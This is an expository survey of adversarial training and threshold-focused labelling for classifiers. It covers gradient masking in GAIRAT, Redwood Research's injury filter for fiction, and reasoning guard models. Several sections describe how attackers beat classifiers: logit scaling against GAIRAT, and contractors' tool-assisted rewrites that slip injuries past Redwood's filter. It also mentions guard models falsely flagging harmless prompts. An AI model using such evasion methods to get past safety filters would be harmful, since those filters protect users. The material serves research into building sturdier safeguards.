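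The method did well in its own tests, which used PGD with 20 steps and a stronger version, PGD+, with five random starts of 40 steps each. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about one percentage point. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then repeated both attacks but multiplied the logits by 10 before this conversion, only while searching for the altered image. They still judged success by the network's ordinary decision.

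| Attack | Standard adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| PGD+ | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logits × 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| PGD+, logits × 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |
| Worst of the four | 46.08% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT's lead of 4 to 7 points became a deficit of about 3 when each network was tested under the attack that lowered its accuracy most. The size of the deficit is uncertain because the figures come from separately trained networks, but GAIRAT's fall of 7 to 10 points is too large to be chance variation in training. The GAIRAT network kept some protection, since its accuracy stayed well above zero under the attack.

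Hitaj and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to gradient masking, meaning that training made the loss gradient unreliable for finding attacks without moving the boundary far enough from the examples. Adding more PGD steps doesn't reveal this, because every step relies on the same loss. They argue that the unequal weights caused the masking and that scaling the logits restores a useful gradient.

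A small calculation suggests one way this could work. Suppose the right class has a logit of 0.4 and two wrong classes have logits of 0.3 and 0. The wrong classes then have probabilities of 35% and 26%, so PGD pushes the image almost as strongly toward the class with logit 0 as toward the closer one. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes these probabilities to 27% and 1%, so PGD pushes mainly toward the closer class. A network that hardly trains on easy images may well produce probabilities as flat as those before the multiplication, though Hitaj and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

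The original paper already contained warning signs. In its appendix, Zhang and colleagues report that a different attack, by Carlini and Wagner, reduced the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training to around 40% on a smaller network. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, on a variant of their method. The variant scored 59.64%, against 59.53% for the method it was based on. It used 500,000 extra images and also trained on examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack, so we can't infer from its score how the basic version would do. Hitaj and colleagues suspected that the basic version would do badly but didn't run AutoAttack on it.

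Zhang and colleagues concede that GAIRAT doesn't work equally well against all attacks, and argue that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to. This is a fair point about attacks that make different kinds of change, but it is less convincing here because every attack in the table had the same limit of 0.031 on the change to each colour value. If any of them changes the classifier's answer within that limit, the image is within that distance of the boundary.

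Later researchers tried to repair the weighting. MAIL (2021) replaced the number of steps with a probabilistic margin, the difference between the predicted probability of the right class and that of its strongest rival. But *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as the attacker scaled up the logits. It suggests that earlier methods were mostly designed to resist PGD because AutoAttack was still fairly new. Its own method still treats important images differently, but was designed from the start to resist AutoAttack. By then the logit-scaling attack had also become a routine check, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes it in a series of tests for gradient masking.

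### Saving computation on the rest

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, used distance from the boundary mainly to make training faster. They sort images into three groups, which resemble the "wrong", "right but close" and "right and far" groups of thick-threshold training:

| Group | Unaltered image | Altered image | Share of images | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | wrong | not considered | 18% | 0 |
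| Boundary | right | wrong | 28% | 10 |
| Robust | right | right | 54% | 2 |

Identifying the boundary images would require the search that the method is meant to avoid. BulletTrain therefore again uses scores as a stand-in for distance. It ranks the correctly classified images by how uncertain the network's probabilities are, and uses the network's recent robust accuracy to estimate where to draw the line. The boundary and robust images overlapped on this measure, so Hua and colleagues drew the line cautiously and gave some robust images the full search.

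BulletTrain cut the training time of TRADES by a factor of 2.2, from about 45 hours. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.92% to 85.89%, while robust accuracy against 20-step PGD fell from 56.61% to 56.35%. Skipping the search for the robust group made training 2.7 times faster but reduced robust accuracy to 52.10%. The search evidently still matters for these easy images, although two steps are enough for most of them.

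An experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed a clearer difference between the groups. Searching for changes to every image gave a robust accuracy of 90.6%. Leaving the boundary group out of the search kept robust accuracy below 40%, while leaving out the robust group gave at most 89.2%. Leaving out the outliers gave a result one percentage point higher than searching every image. This is good evidence that most of the benefit of adversarial training comes from images near the boundary.

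Hua and colleagues also tried the idea with AugMix, which trains networks to cope with common image damage such as blur and noise. Augmenting only 35% of the images left accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images unchanged at 88.8% and made training 1.7 times faster.

Against PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts, TRADES scored 54.33% without BulletTrain and 54.32% with it. This is only partly reassuring, because longer PGD searches had also failed to reveal GAIRAT's weakness. BulletTrain's tests included neither AutoAttack nor scaled logits. BulletTrain may be less prone to masking, because it still runs some search on the easy images and keeps them in the loss.

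### A thick boundary is not a thick threshold

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure whose name invites confusion with the spam filters' method. Take an image $x_r$ that the network puts in class $i$, and an altered version $x_s$ that it puts in class $j$. Let $g_{ij}$ be the probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$, and let $x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$ run along the line between the two images. The boundary thickness is

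$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha<g_{ij}(x(t))<\beta\}\,dt\right].$$

Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line segment between two points where the difference in class probabilities lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Yang and colleagues mostly used $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.75$. With these values, a linear classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function has a thickness of about $1.95/\|w\|$, where $w$ is its weight vector, provided the two points are far enough apart.

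A spam filter's band is a setting that determines which messages the filter trains on, while boundary thickness is a property of a trained classifier. A wider band can make the boundary thinner. In the earlier example with two texts, adding a band to the perceptron moved the surface further from the nearest text, but it made the weight vector longer, so the boundary thickness fell from 1.95 to 1.31.

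Yang and colleagues compared three ways of training several networks by testing them on images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, including blur, noise and weather. Training without a penalty on large weights gave the thinnest boundaries and the lowest accuracy on these images. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, gave the thickest boundaries and the highest accuracy. They also varied five other aspects of training in adversarially trained networks, and thicker boundaries again went with higher robust accuracy, as well as less overfitting. The average distance from the boundary, as far as they could estimate it, didn't distinguish the better networks from the worse ones.

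They then designed "noisy mixup" to thicken the boundary further by blending some images with pure noise, which has a class of its own:

| CIFAR-10 test | Mixup | Noisy mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Ordinary damage | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| Attack designed on another network | 46.3% | 78.0% |
| PGD on the network itself, 8 levels | 2.0% | 11.7% |

The gains help against ordinary damage and against attackers who can't see the network, but attackers who can see it still succeed almost nine times in ten, far more often than against the adversarially trained networks above.

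Thickness alone also can't make an input hard to flip. Halving all of a linear classifier's weights, including its offset, doubles the thickness but leaves every decision unchanged, so each input is as easy to flip as before. The correlation Yang and colleagues found more plausibly arises because the training methods that increase thickness also help in other ways.

### From pixels to words

All of these results come from small images. The later papers give clearer evidence of GAIRAT's weakness than of any lasting gain from its weights. The methods also depend on small continuous changes, which text doesn't allow. PGD can brighten a pixel slightly, but replacing "kill" with "k1ll" can't be done by degrees, and a point halfway between two words doesn't correspond to any text. The number of PGD steps therefore doesn't directly measure how many edits a spammer would need.

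BulletTrain's sorting of examples seems easier to transfer, because it only requires a way to alter each example. A moderation team could apply a set of spelling tricks and paraphrases to each training text, see which texts the classifier then labels differently, and concentrate its effort on those. It should then test the retrained classifier with a different kind of attack from the one used to choose those texts, since GAIRAT looked strong under the kind of attack used to set its example weights.

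Label noise would probably be a greater concern with GAIRAT than with BulletTrain, because GAIRAT gives nearly full weight to images that a person mislabelled and the network classified correctly. BulletTrain still trains on such images but doesn't search for harder versions of them.

Borderline text poses a further problem for adversarial training because a small edit can change the correct label. "I will kill you" may be a threat, but "I will kill you at chess" almost certainly isn't. Adversarial training assumes that every input within $\epsilon$ of the original deserves the same label, which is usually safe when nobody can see the difference. A text classifier trained to treat all such neighbours alike would learn to block both sentences.

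## Which threshold to train near: the injury classifier, 2021 and 2022

A classifier that outputs probabilities has an obvious midpoint at 50%, but its operator may block everything that scores above 1%. Examples near one of these thresholds are far from the other, so anyone training on near-threshold examples has to choose between them. Most of the spam filters described above used the same threshold for training and blocking, so their designers rarely faced this choice, although Yih and colleagues' two-stage method dealt with a version of the problem. In 2021 the choice led to a dispute over a filter that was supposed to let almost no harmful text through.

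### A filter for injuries in fiction

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, introduced the filter in a 2021 post by Buck Shlegeris, *Redwood Research's current project*. A language model reads three sentences of a fan fiction story and writes the next one. A classifier then scores how likely it is that someone is injured in the new sentence. If the score is above the operating threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates others until one passes.

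The team wanted the system never to describe an injury, while still writing sentences that readers liked about as much as unfiltered ones. It saw the task as practice for preventing failures in future AI systems, where a single mistake could be catastrophic. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. Damage to skeletons and robots didn't count, and labellers had to ask how to treat cases involving vampires.

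In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) looked for the lowest threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged, and chose thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21% for the finished filter. At these thresholds, the filter blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Raters still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

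This false positive rate is acceptable for a story generator because it can always generate another sentence. A social platform would need a higher threshold or a much more accurate classifier, since it can't ask users to rewrite one in four harmless messages.

### Labelling what barely passes

Labels were harder for Redwood to get than unlabelled sentences, so Shlegeris recommended labelling only snippets (a prompt together with its new sentence) that the classifier barely accepts. Suppose the system accepts snippets that the classifier rates at least 99% likely to be safe, which is an operating threshold of 1% on the injury score. He argued that checking snippets above 1% is pointless because the system blocks them anyway. A calibrated classifier misses injuries in 0.9% of the snippets it rates 99.1% safe and 0.1% of those it rates 99.9% safe. A labeller who checks 1,000 snippets of each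 kind would therefore expect to find nine missed injuries in the first batch and one in the second.

Near-threshold snippets yield nine times as many errors per label, but the lower-scoring snippets can still contain more errors in total. If 1,000 snippets score 0.9% and 50,000 score 0.1%, the near-threshold group contains 9 missed injuries and the other group contains 50. Near-threshold sampling could therefore leave most errors undiscovered.

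The calculation also assumes that the classifier's scores are calibrated. Shlegeris described the project's public demo, which had a threshold of 10%, as "extremely uncalibrated" and said the real chance of injury at that score was much lower. If every score were ten times too high, the ratio would still be nine, but finding one error near the threshold would take about 1,100 labels instead of 110. If the real risk were the same at both scores, the advantage would disappear.

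Of the 1,000 snippets that score 0.9%, 991 are harmless ones that the classifier accepted narrowly. Should the team train on those too? In ordinary training with log loss, each example pushes its own log odds by the difference between its label (1 for injury, 0 for none) and its score $p$. The total pushes on this batch are

$$\underbrace{9\times(1-0.009)}_{\text{injuries, up}}\approx 8.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{991\times 0.009}_{\text{harmless, down}}\approx 8.9.$$

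The upward and downward pushes cancel out, so the classifier can improve only by learning what distinguishes the nine injuries from the rest. If the team trained on the nine errors alone, every push would be upward, and the classifier might just block more of everything near the threshold. This is a fairly good argument for including the close calls, as thick-threshold training does, at least when the classifier is well calibrated.

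Unlike thick-threshold training, though, Shlegeris's rule covers only one side of the threshold, since he would leave narrowly blocked snippets unlabelled.

### No free lunch in finding mistakes

Shlegeris was more doubtful about other ways of finding mistakes. He argued informally, in what he called a no-free-lunch theorem, that any method that picks out texts the classifier has probably misjudged could also run in the deployed system and improve its decisions directly.

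Suppose a second classifier flags 100 of 10,000 snippets that the main classifier accepted, and 10 of the 100 turn out to contain injuries. The team could label the 100 and train on them, but it could also block them, which would stop all 10 snippets with injuries along with 90 harmless ones. There is a similar choice when the system has rejected 99 snippets for a prompt and accepts the hundredth. That snippet is unusually suspicious, so a labeller should check it, but the system could also become stricter after each rejection.

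Shlegeris still considered such methods useful. Running several classifiers on every text takes a lot of compute, and training a single classifier to reproduce their combined output could save most of it.

The argument arguably applies to labelling near the threshold too, though he treated that as an exception. If texts just below the threshold are the most suspicious of those that pass, the operator can lower the threshold and block them without labelling anything. Labels are useful because they can teach the classifier which of those texts to let through again. The argument is weaker for methods that no operator could run on every text, such as paying a person to search for mistakes for half an hour.

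Ziegler and colleagues reasoned similarly that a language model might not make a good attacker, because if it knew more than their best classifier, they could use that knowledge to build a better classifier. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 podcast interview, Filan objected that using a model to search for failures would also produce new human labels. Ziegler accepted the point and said the paper had perhaps overstated its case. He still doubted that a model with the same starting knowledge as the classifier could reliably find failures without new data.

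### Fifty percent or the operating threshold

One reader of Shlegeris's post replied that the team should label snippets that score around 50%, because those labels provide the most information. The reader argued that a snippet either involves an injury or it doesn't, so a score of 1% reflects the classifier's uncertainty rather than a slight injury, and training should reduce that uncertainty where it is greatest.

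With a calibrated classifier, the average information in a label is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This gives 1 bit at a score of 50% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. The average size of the push in training, $2p(1-p)$, is also 25 times as large at 50%. So the reader was right that a typical label there teaches the classifier more.

Another reader answered that the goal was to make fewer wrong decisions at the operating threshold. Raising an injurious snippet's score from 50% to 100% doesn't change the decision, because the system blocks it either way, while raising it from 0.9% to 1.1% corrects a mistake. The reader who favoured 50% replied that half the snippets there are harmless, so learning to let them through is also useful, and that learning to tell good from bad in general matters more than correcting any one snippet.

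We can compare these positions by putting a price on each kind of mistake. A threshold of 1% makes sense if a missed injury is 99 times as bad as a blocked harmless snippet, because passing and blocking then have the same expected cost at a score of 1%. Suppose that labelling a snippet corrects the decision on that snippet and changes nothing else:

| Injury score | Current decision | Chance that it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected saving from a label |
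|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Pass | 0.1% | 99 | 0.10 |
| 0.9% | Pass | 0.9% | 99 | 0.89 |
| 1.1% | Block | 98.9% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50% | Block | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 99% | Block | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |

Labels near the operating threshold are about twice as valuable as labels at 50%. They are about equally valuable on both sides of the threshold, because errors just below it are rarer but more harmful than errors just above it. Shlegeris's one-sided rule therefore makes sense only if blocking harmless snippets does very little harm. That was roughly Redwood's situation until the stories started getting worse.

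The table is too simple, though, because the classifier will probably never see the labelled snippet again, so the benefit has to come from changes in the scores of other snippets. A third reader suggested that the best place to label depends on how far those scores move. If one round of training moves them only slightly, it can change decisions only on snippets already close to the operating threshold, so the team should label there. If training can move a score all the way to the correct side, it matters how likely each mistake is and how serious it is, as in the table.

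In log odds, a score of 50% is 0 and a score of 1% is about −4.6. Suppose a round of training moves the scores of similar snippets by 0.5 in the right direction. A missed injury at 0.7% rises to 1.15%, so the system now blocks it, but a harmless snippet at 50% falls only to 38%, so the system still blocks it. With a move of 5, the harmless snippet would fall to 0.7% and pass. Labels on snippets that score 50% can therefore change decisions, but only if training has a large effect on similar snippets.

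I think the main remaining disagreement is whether training on examples at one score improves a classifier at another. Shlegeris's listed failures include a character who drops her baby while running and a gunshot whose result the story only hints at. Labelling scuffles that score 50%, where it's unclear whether someone got a bruise, may do little to teach a classifier that dropping a baby counts as an injury. But a classifier that got better at recognizing injuries in general might get both right.

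Ziegler and colleagues tried a related change, to the loss function. They noticed that the usual loss falls by the same amount when a classifier raises its score for an injurious snippet from 50% to 100% as when it raises it from 1% to 2%, since both double the probability of the correct label. With a threshold of 2%, only the second change matters. They designed loss functions that took more account of the threshold, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the original. This is weak evidence that attention to the operating threshold matters less than the calculations suggest, because they didn't change which snippets were labeled or collect rigorous data on the outcome.

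### The 2022 experiment

The paper tested adversarial training, with both people and programs searching for injuries that the classifier missed. The team used these training data:

| Source | Snippets | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with generated continuations | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks that contractors wrote by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases of those attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
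| Rewrites that contractors made with special tools | 4,904 | 62% |

The tools highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. At each stage the team swapped ordinary snippets for an equal number of adversarial ones, so that every classifier trained on 166,210 examples. It treated snippets labeled "unsure" as injurious during training, which made the classifiers more likely to block borderline cases.

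Ziegler and colleagues don't report using the near-threshold selection that Shlegeris recommended. According to their appendix, they found the initial snippets with keyword rules, such as "sliced" near a word for a weapon but not near a word for food. They kept paraphrases that the classifier accepted, regardless of how narrowly. Ziegler told Filan that the team also labelled snippets on which several classifiers disagreed. This made each label more useful, but the team didn't think the improvement was large enough to include in the paper. We therefore can't tell from the published results whether labelling near the operating threshold works.

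The adversarial data may include some close calls by accident. Contractors could submit a snippet for training once its score fell below 5%, but the final thresholds were around 0.2%. An injurious snippet that scored 1% counted as a successful attack when the team collected it, although the final system would have blocked a snippet with that score. The paper doesn't separate these snippets from those below 0.2%, so we can't compare their effects.

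The team tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury:

| Training data | Injuries missed | Estimated failure rate after filtering (95% interval) | Harmless snippets blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data only | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) | 27.8% |
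| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) | 24.5% |

Filtering cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%, a factor of 800, before any adversarial training. Most of that reduction seems to come from the very low threshold, which the team could use because the generator had so many acceptable ways to continue a story.

The further fall to 0.002% is not evidence of improvement, because the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. The estimates differ mainly because they give more weight to prompts for which the system rejects many sentences, since each extra attempt is another chance for an injury to get through. The team also compared the classifiers at twenty thresholds from 0.01% to 10% and found no meaningful difference on ordinary snippets, so adversarial training did no visible damage there.

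The clearest gain was against people who were trying to beat the classifier. The table shows how long contractors took, on average, to find an injury that it missed:

| Attack | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With tools | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Contractors using the tools got about 2.3 injuries an hour past the final classifier, half the 4.6 they had got past the original. They searched against the new classifier and could see its scores, whereas Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers had reused old word lists after the filter was retrained. The improvement therefore held up against some adaptation. Still, a contractor with tools needed only slightly longer to beat the final classifier than a contractor without tools had needed to beat the original, so better attack tools offset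 most of the improvement.

Some of the protection also carried over to a new kind of attack. Classifiers trained only on handwritten attacks and paraphrases were harder to beat with tool-assisted rewrites than the original classifier was. But the contractors who wrote the handwritten attacks and the tool-assisted rewrites had the same task, so this is a fairly mild test of a held-out attack.

### What the team concluded afterwards

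Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement of the paper, calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". In a September 2022 reassessment, the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal of a system with no known failures.

Most of the adversarial examples were borderline. The contractors had to lower the score as far as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote injuries that were hard for anyone to recognise. In one example, a character's remark only implies that her companion slit someone's throat the day before. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples and 0.4% of the ordinary ones. By mistake, the labellers of the test snippets had no "unsure" option, so many doubtful snippets counted as injuries. The doubled search time may therefore partly measure how long it takes to find a sentence that two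 labellers will agree to call an injury.

A researcher then looked for something more blatant. After about 40 minutes with the tools, he had a snippet stating outright that a man died instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The content is unambiguous, but its score is quite close to the operating threshold of 0.18%. Near-threshold sampling could well catch such a snippet if it turned up in ordinary traffic, but a snippet that someone built word by word to pass the filter is unlikely to appear there before an attacker uses it.

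The team also found that the classifier hadn't fitted the adversarial data. It scored more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set below 50%, although labellers had marked about two thirds of them as injurious. But Ziegler and colleagues report that, at the operating thresholds, each classifier missed very few injuries in validation data of the kinds it had trained on. After training, these injuries seem to have scored above 0.2% but well below 50%. If so, the classifier was closer to the case where training moves scores only modestly, which favours labelling near the operating threshold. Some of the rewrites may have scored between 0.2% and 5% from the start, though, so it isn't clear how far training moved them.

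Redwood gave several explanations for the weak results, which it described as informed speculation. One is that it should have trained the classifier on blatant injuries. The contractors mostly produced subtle ones, and a blatant failure remained, but nobody tested whether training on blatant examples would have removed such failures.

The team also thought it should have retrained much more often. It updated the classifier only once while contractors were collecting training data with the final tools, and many contractors kept repeating a few simple tactics. Frequent retraining might have made those tactics stop working and forced the contractors to try others. That seems plausible to me, given how quickly retrained spam filters recovered from known word lists, but the team didn't compare retraining schedules.

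The most worrying explanation is that the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Rewritten snippets often read oddly, so a classifier could learn to flag odd wording without getting better at recognising injuries. The team suspected that this accounted for much of the apparent gain. It would explain the lack of improvement on ordinary snippets, but a simpler explanation is that the original classifier missed too few injuries there for any improvement to show. The gain against attacks written without the tools doesn't rule out style recognition, because the classifier had also trained on handwritten attacks.

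Ziegler told Filan that he would also have defined the task differently, so that the evaluation counted only clear injuries as failures while the training labels covered a wider range of doubtful cases. This puts the safety margin in the labeling policy instead of the classifier's score. The classifier could then misjudge an ambiguous sentence without causing a real failure, but it would also block more sentences that most readers would consider harmless.

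## Moderation systems and guard models, 2022 to 2026

Redwood didn't publish a test of labelling near the operating threshold, but companies that moderate real traffic had good reason to try it, because their classifiers screen millions of posts, adverts and chatbot conversations and people can label only a few thousand. By 2025 the developers of guard models were also training again on examples near the threshold, and they reported small gains.

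### Choosing what reviewers label

OpenAI's moderation team needed harmful examples, which are rare in ordinary traffic. In the pipeline that Markov and colleagues describe, the current classifier scores a large random sample of production texts. Three methods then choose which of them reviewers will label:

- Random sampling keeps part of the data representative of ordinary traffic.
- High-score sampling picks at random from texts that score above a certain level in some category, since these are likely to be harmful.
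- Uncertainty sampling picks the texts that score closest to 0.5.

Uncertainty sampling selects examples scored near 0.5, so it samples near the threshold for an operator who blocks at 0.5. A developer who blocks at 0.1 gets few labels near the threshold, a problem that Shlegeris and his readers disagreed about. The team trains on every example the reviewers label, so the new data includes both the classifier's errors and the close calls it got right.

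Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with random sampling alone. Each version started from 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and the team labelled about 2,000 of these and added them to the training data.

| Category | Share of random sample | Share of mixed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
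| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% |

At these rates, labeling 2,000 texts would turn up about 37 self-harm texts with the mixture and two with random sampling. The classifier trained on the mixed sample improved more in every category. But the team didn't test uncertainty sampling separately, and high-score sampling, which is designed to find harmful texts, may well account for most of the difference.

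Picking the texts closest to the threshold can also waste labels on near-copies of one message. To limit this when selecting data for its ShieldGemma guard models, released in 2024, Google grouped texts by similarity, took those with the smallest margins, and then drew from each group in turn. If 800 of the 1,000 closest texts were versions of one chain letter, reviewers would see only a few of them. OpenAI's team had left out this kind of diversity sampling because of the computation it required.

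### Expert labels for adverts

In August 2025, Google Research (2025) published a method for training language models with far fewer labels, which it had tried on classifying unsafe adverts. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describes it as a loop:

1. A language model with few or no examples to go on labels a large collection of texts.
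2. A clustering program finds places where texts labelled harmful and texts labelled harmless overlap.
3. Experts label examples from these overlaps.
4. The team fine-tunes the model on the expert labels, looks for new conflicts and repeats the process, tracking how well the model agrees with the experts.

A model might call one diet pill advert misleading and another acceptable when the two differ in one phrase. If the experts agree with both labels, training on the pair teaches the model that the phrase matters. If they give both adverts the same label, one of the model's labels was wrong. The method therefore trains the model on both its errors and its correct close calls. It could also find some confident mistakes, because it looks for similar texts with conflicting labels, whether or not their scores are near the threshold.

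The usual measure of agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If the model and the expert each call 5% of adverts harmful, they would agree on 90.5% by chance. An observed agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of only 0.47.

*Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, an automated news summary from PulseAugur, reports that Google's active learning method reduced the training data from 100,000 examples to under 500 and improved agreement with experts by up to 65%. If the 65% is a relative gain in kappa, it could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.33 or from 0.50 to 0.83. The reduction in data is at least 200-fold, which is large but well short of the 10,000-fold in the title.

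These figures don't show how much the selection contributed. Careful expert labels would probably help even on randomly chosen adverts, and the credit in the title goes to "high-fidelity labels".

### Examples a guard model gets right only sometimes

Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning varies between runs, so developers can run the model several times on the same text and see how often its verdict is correct. A text with mixed results is close to the model's decision boundary.

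In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models in two stages. They first trained models of three sizes on about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. To find examples near the decision threshold, they then ran each model several times on its training examples and kept the ones it got right at least once and wrong at least once. The second stage trained the model to prefer the right answer and its reasoning over the wrong one.

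The selected examples include close calls that the model usually gets right as well as examples it usually gets wrong. Weights range from 0.8 to 1.2 and are higher for examples it usually gets wrong. In the final version, three other models trained on different parts of the data also helped find examples that drew both right and wrong answers. The table shows the average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on tests of harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

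| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| Plus the model's own mixed examples | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| Plus mixed examples from other models | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

The full second stage added between 0.7 and 1.0 points at every model size, but the results varied by task. The smallest model's score on harmful prompts fell from 78.57 to 77.18, while its score for recognising refusals rose by three points. The second stage repeats some of the ordinary training, and Liu and colleagues didn't train another model for the same extra amount on easy examples for comparison.

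A later replication casts doubt on the gain. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the smallest model without the second stage. It scored 81.93, and the released GuardReasoner scored 82.05. This difference is negligible because scores in Na's experiments had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points between training runs.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, came closer to separately testing borderline examples that the model classifies correctly. They ran a guard model four times on each example in WildGuardMix, a large public training set, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They selected the examples it got right two or three times and left out those it got right once or never, apparently because many of these could be mislabeled.

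Four runs give only a rough estimate of how close an example is to the boundary. An example the model gets right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of selection, compared with 62.5% for one it gets right half the time. Because easy examples are so numerous, many of them will probably be selected too.

Sreedhar and colleagues added extra copies of the selected examples to the original training set and retrained the model. Its average F1 on safety tests rose from 0.841 to 0.848. However, a different model trained on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning reached 0.846 to 0.847 without special treatment of difficult examples. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered the overall score.

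The experiment has no control that gives the model a second round of training on randomly chosen examples, so the extra training itself could explain the gain. None of the studies in this section isolates the effect of training on examples near the threshold that the classifier already labels correctly. That would require training at least two classifiers from the same starting point on the same errors, with one also getting these examples and the other getting an equal number of random ones.

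### When the label is in doubt

Gains of less than a point are small compared with the uncertainty in the test labels. Liu and colleagues took examples that GuardReasoner had apparently misclassified and asked three people, who could see its verdicts and explanations, to relabel them. On tests of harmful prompts, the corrected labels raised the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 from 81.09 to 89.92, GPT-4o's from 78.00 to 81.28, and that of Meta's Llama Guard 3 from 68.47 to 69.37.

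The procedure favours GuardReasoner, since the annotators saw its reasoning and rechecked only the cases marked as its errors. But the other models' scores improved too, which suggests some of the original labels were wrong or at least debatable. If so, many of the "errors" that a guard model trains on may be disagreements about the policy.

People who label hateful posts often disagree. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which agreement between the researchers, amateur annotators and experts was only 14%.

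Harmless texts that resemble harmful ones are a separate problem, because people usually agree that they are harmless. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about computers, but a classifier may flag it because of the word "kill". XSTest is a collection of prompts that tests for this mistake. The papers on GuardReasoner and Safety Through Reasoning use a version that tests guards on chatbot responses. They report F1, which combines false positives with missed harm. The largest GuardReasoner scores 94.3, and an older guard model, WildGuard, scores 94.7. These scores don't show whether training on mixed examples reduced false positives.

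OpenAI's classifier raised false alarms about words such as "black", so the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The policy clearly prohibits one text in each pair and allows the other, so training on them is much safer than training on disputed posts. The team also didn't have to wait for such texts to turn up near the threshold.

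### How training can move a policy line by accident

A content policy may not cover posts that quote a slur in order to complain about it. If half of all reviewers would call such a post harmful, and the near-threshold sample contains ten of these posts with one reviewer labeling each, there is a 34% chance that at least seven get the same label. Training on them could make the classifier block nearly all such complaints, or allow nearly all of them, although nobody has chosen either rule.

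A random sample of the same size might contain none of these posts. Near-threshold sampling collects them if the classifier is unsure about them, so a few arbitrary labels can have a large effect.

Part of the problem is that ordinary training treats each label as certain. With a label of "harmful", the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1. If several reviewers label each post, the team can train on the share $q$ who called it harmful instead:

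$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

This loss is lowest when the score $p$ equals $q$, so the score for a post that divides reviewers evenly should stay near 0.5. The operator still has to decide whether to block the post, but can make that decision openly when setting the threshold.

GuardReasoner's second stage does almost the opposite, giving the most weight to mixed examples where the model usually disagrees with the label. Some of those labels will be wrong or disputed. Sreedhar and colleagues' selection rule is more cautious, but it also discards real errors that the model could have learned from.

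### A third label, a reviewer or a clearer rule

Some guard models have a separate label for doubtful cases. Nvidia's Aegis Guard uses "Needs Caution" and comes in two versions, one that counts these cases as harmful and another that counts them as harmless. The F1 scores that Liu and colleagues list for the two versions show how much depends on this choice:

| Test of harmful prompts | "Needs Caution" counts as harmful | "Needs Caution" counts as harmless |
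|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| ToxicChat | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| HarmBench | 77.7 | 70.5 |
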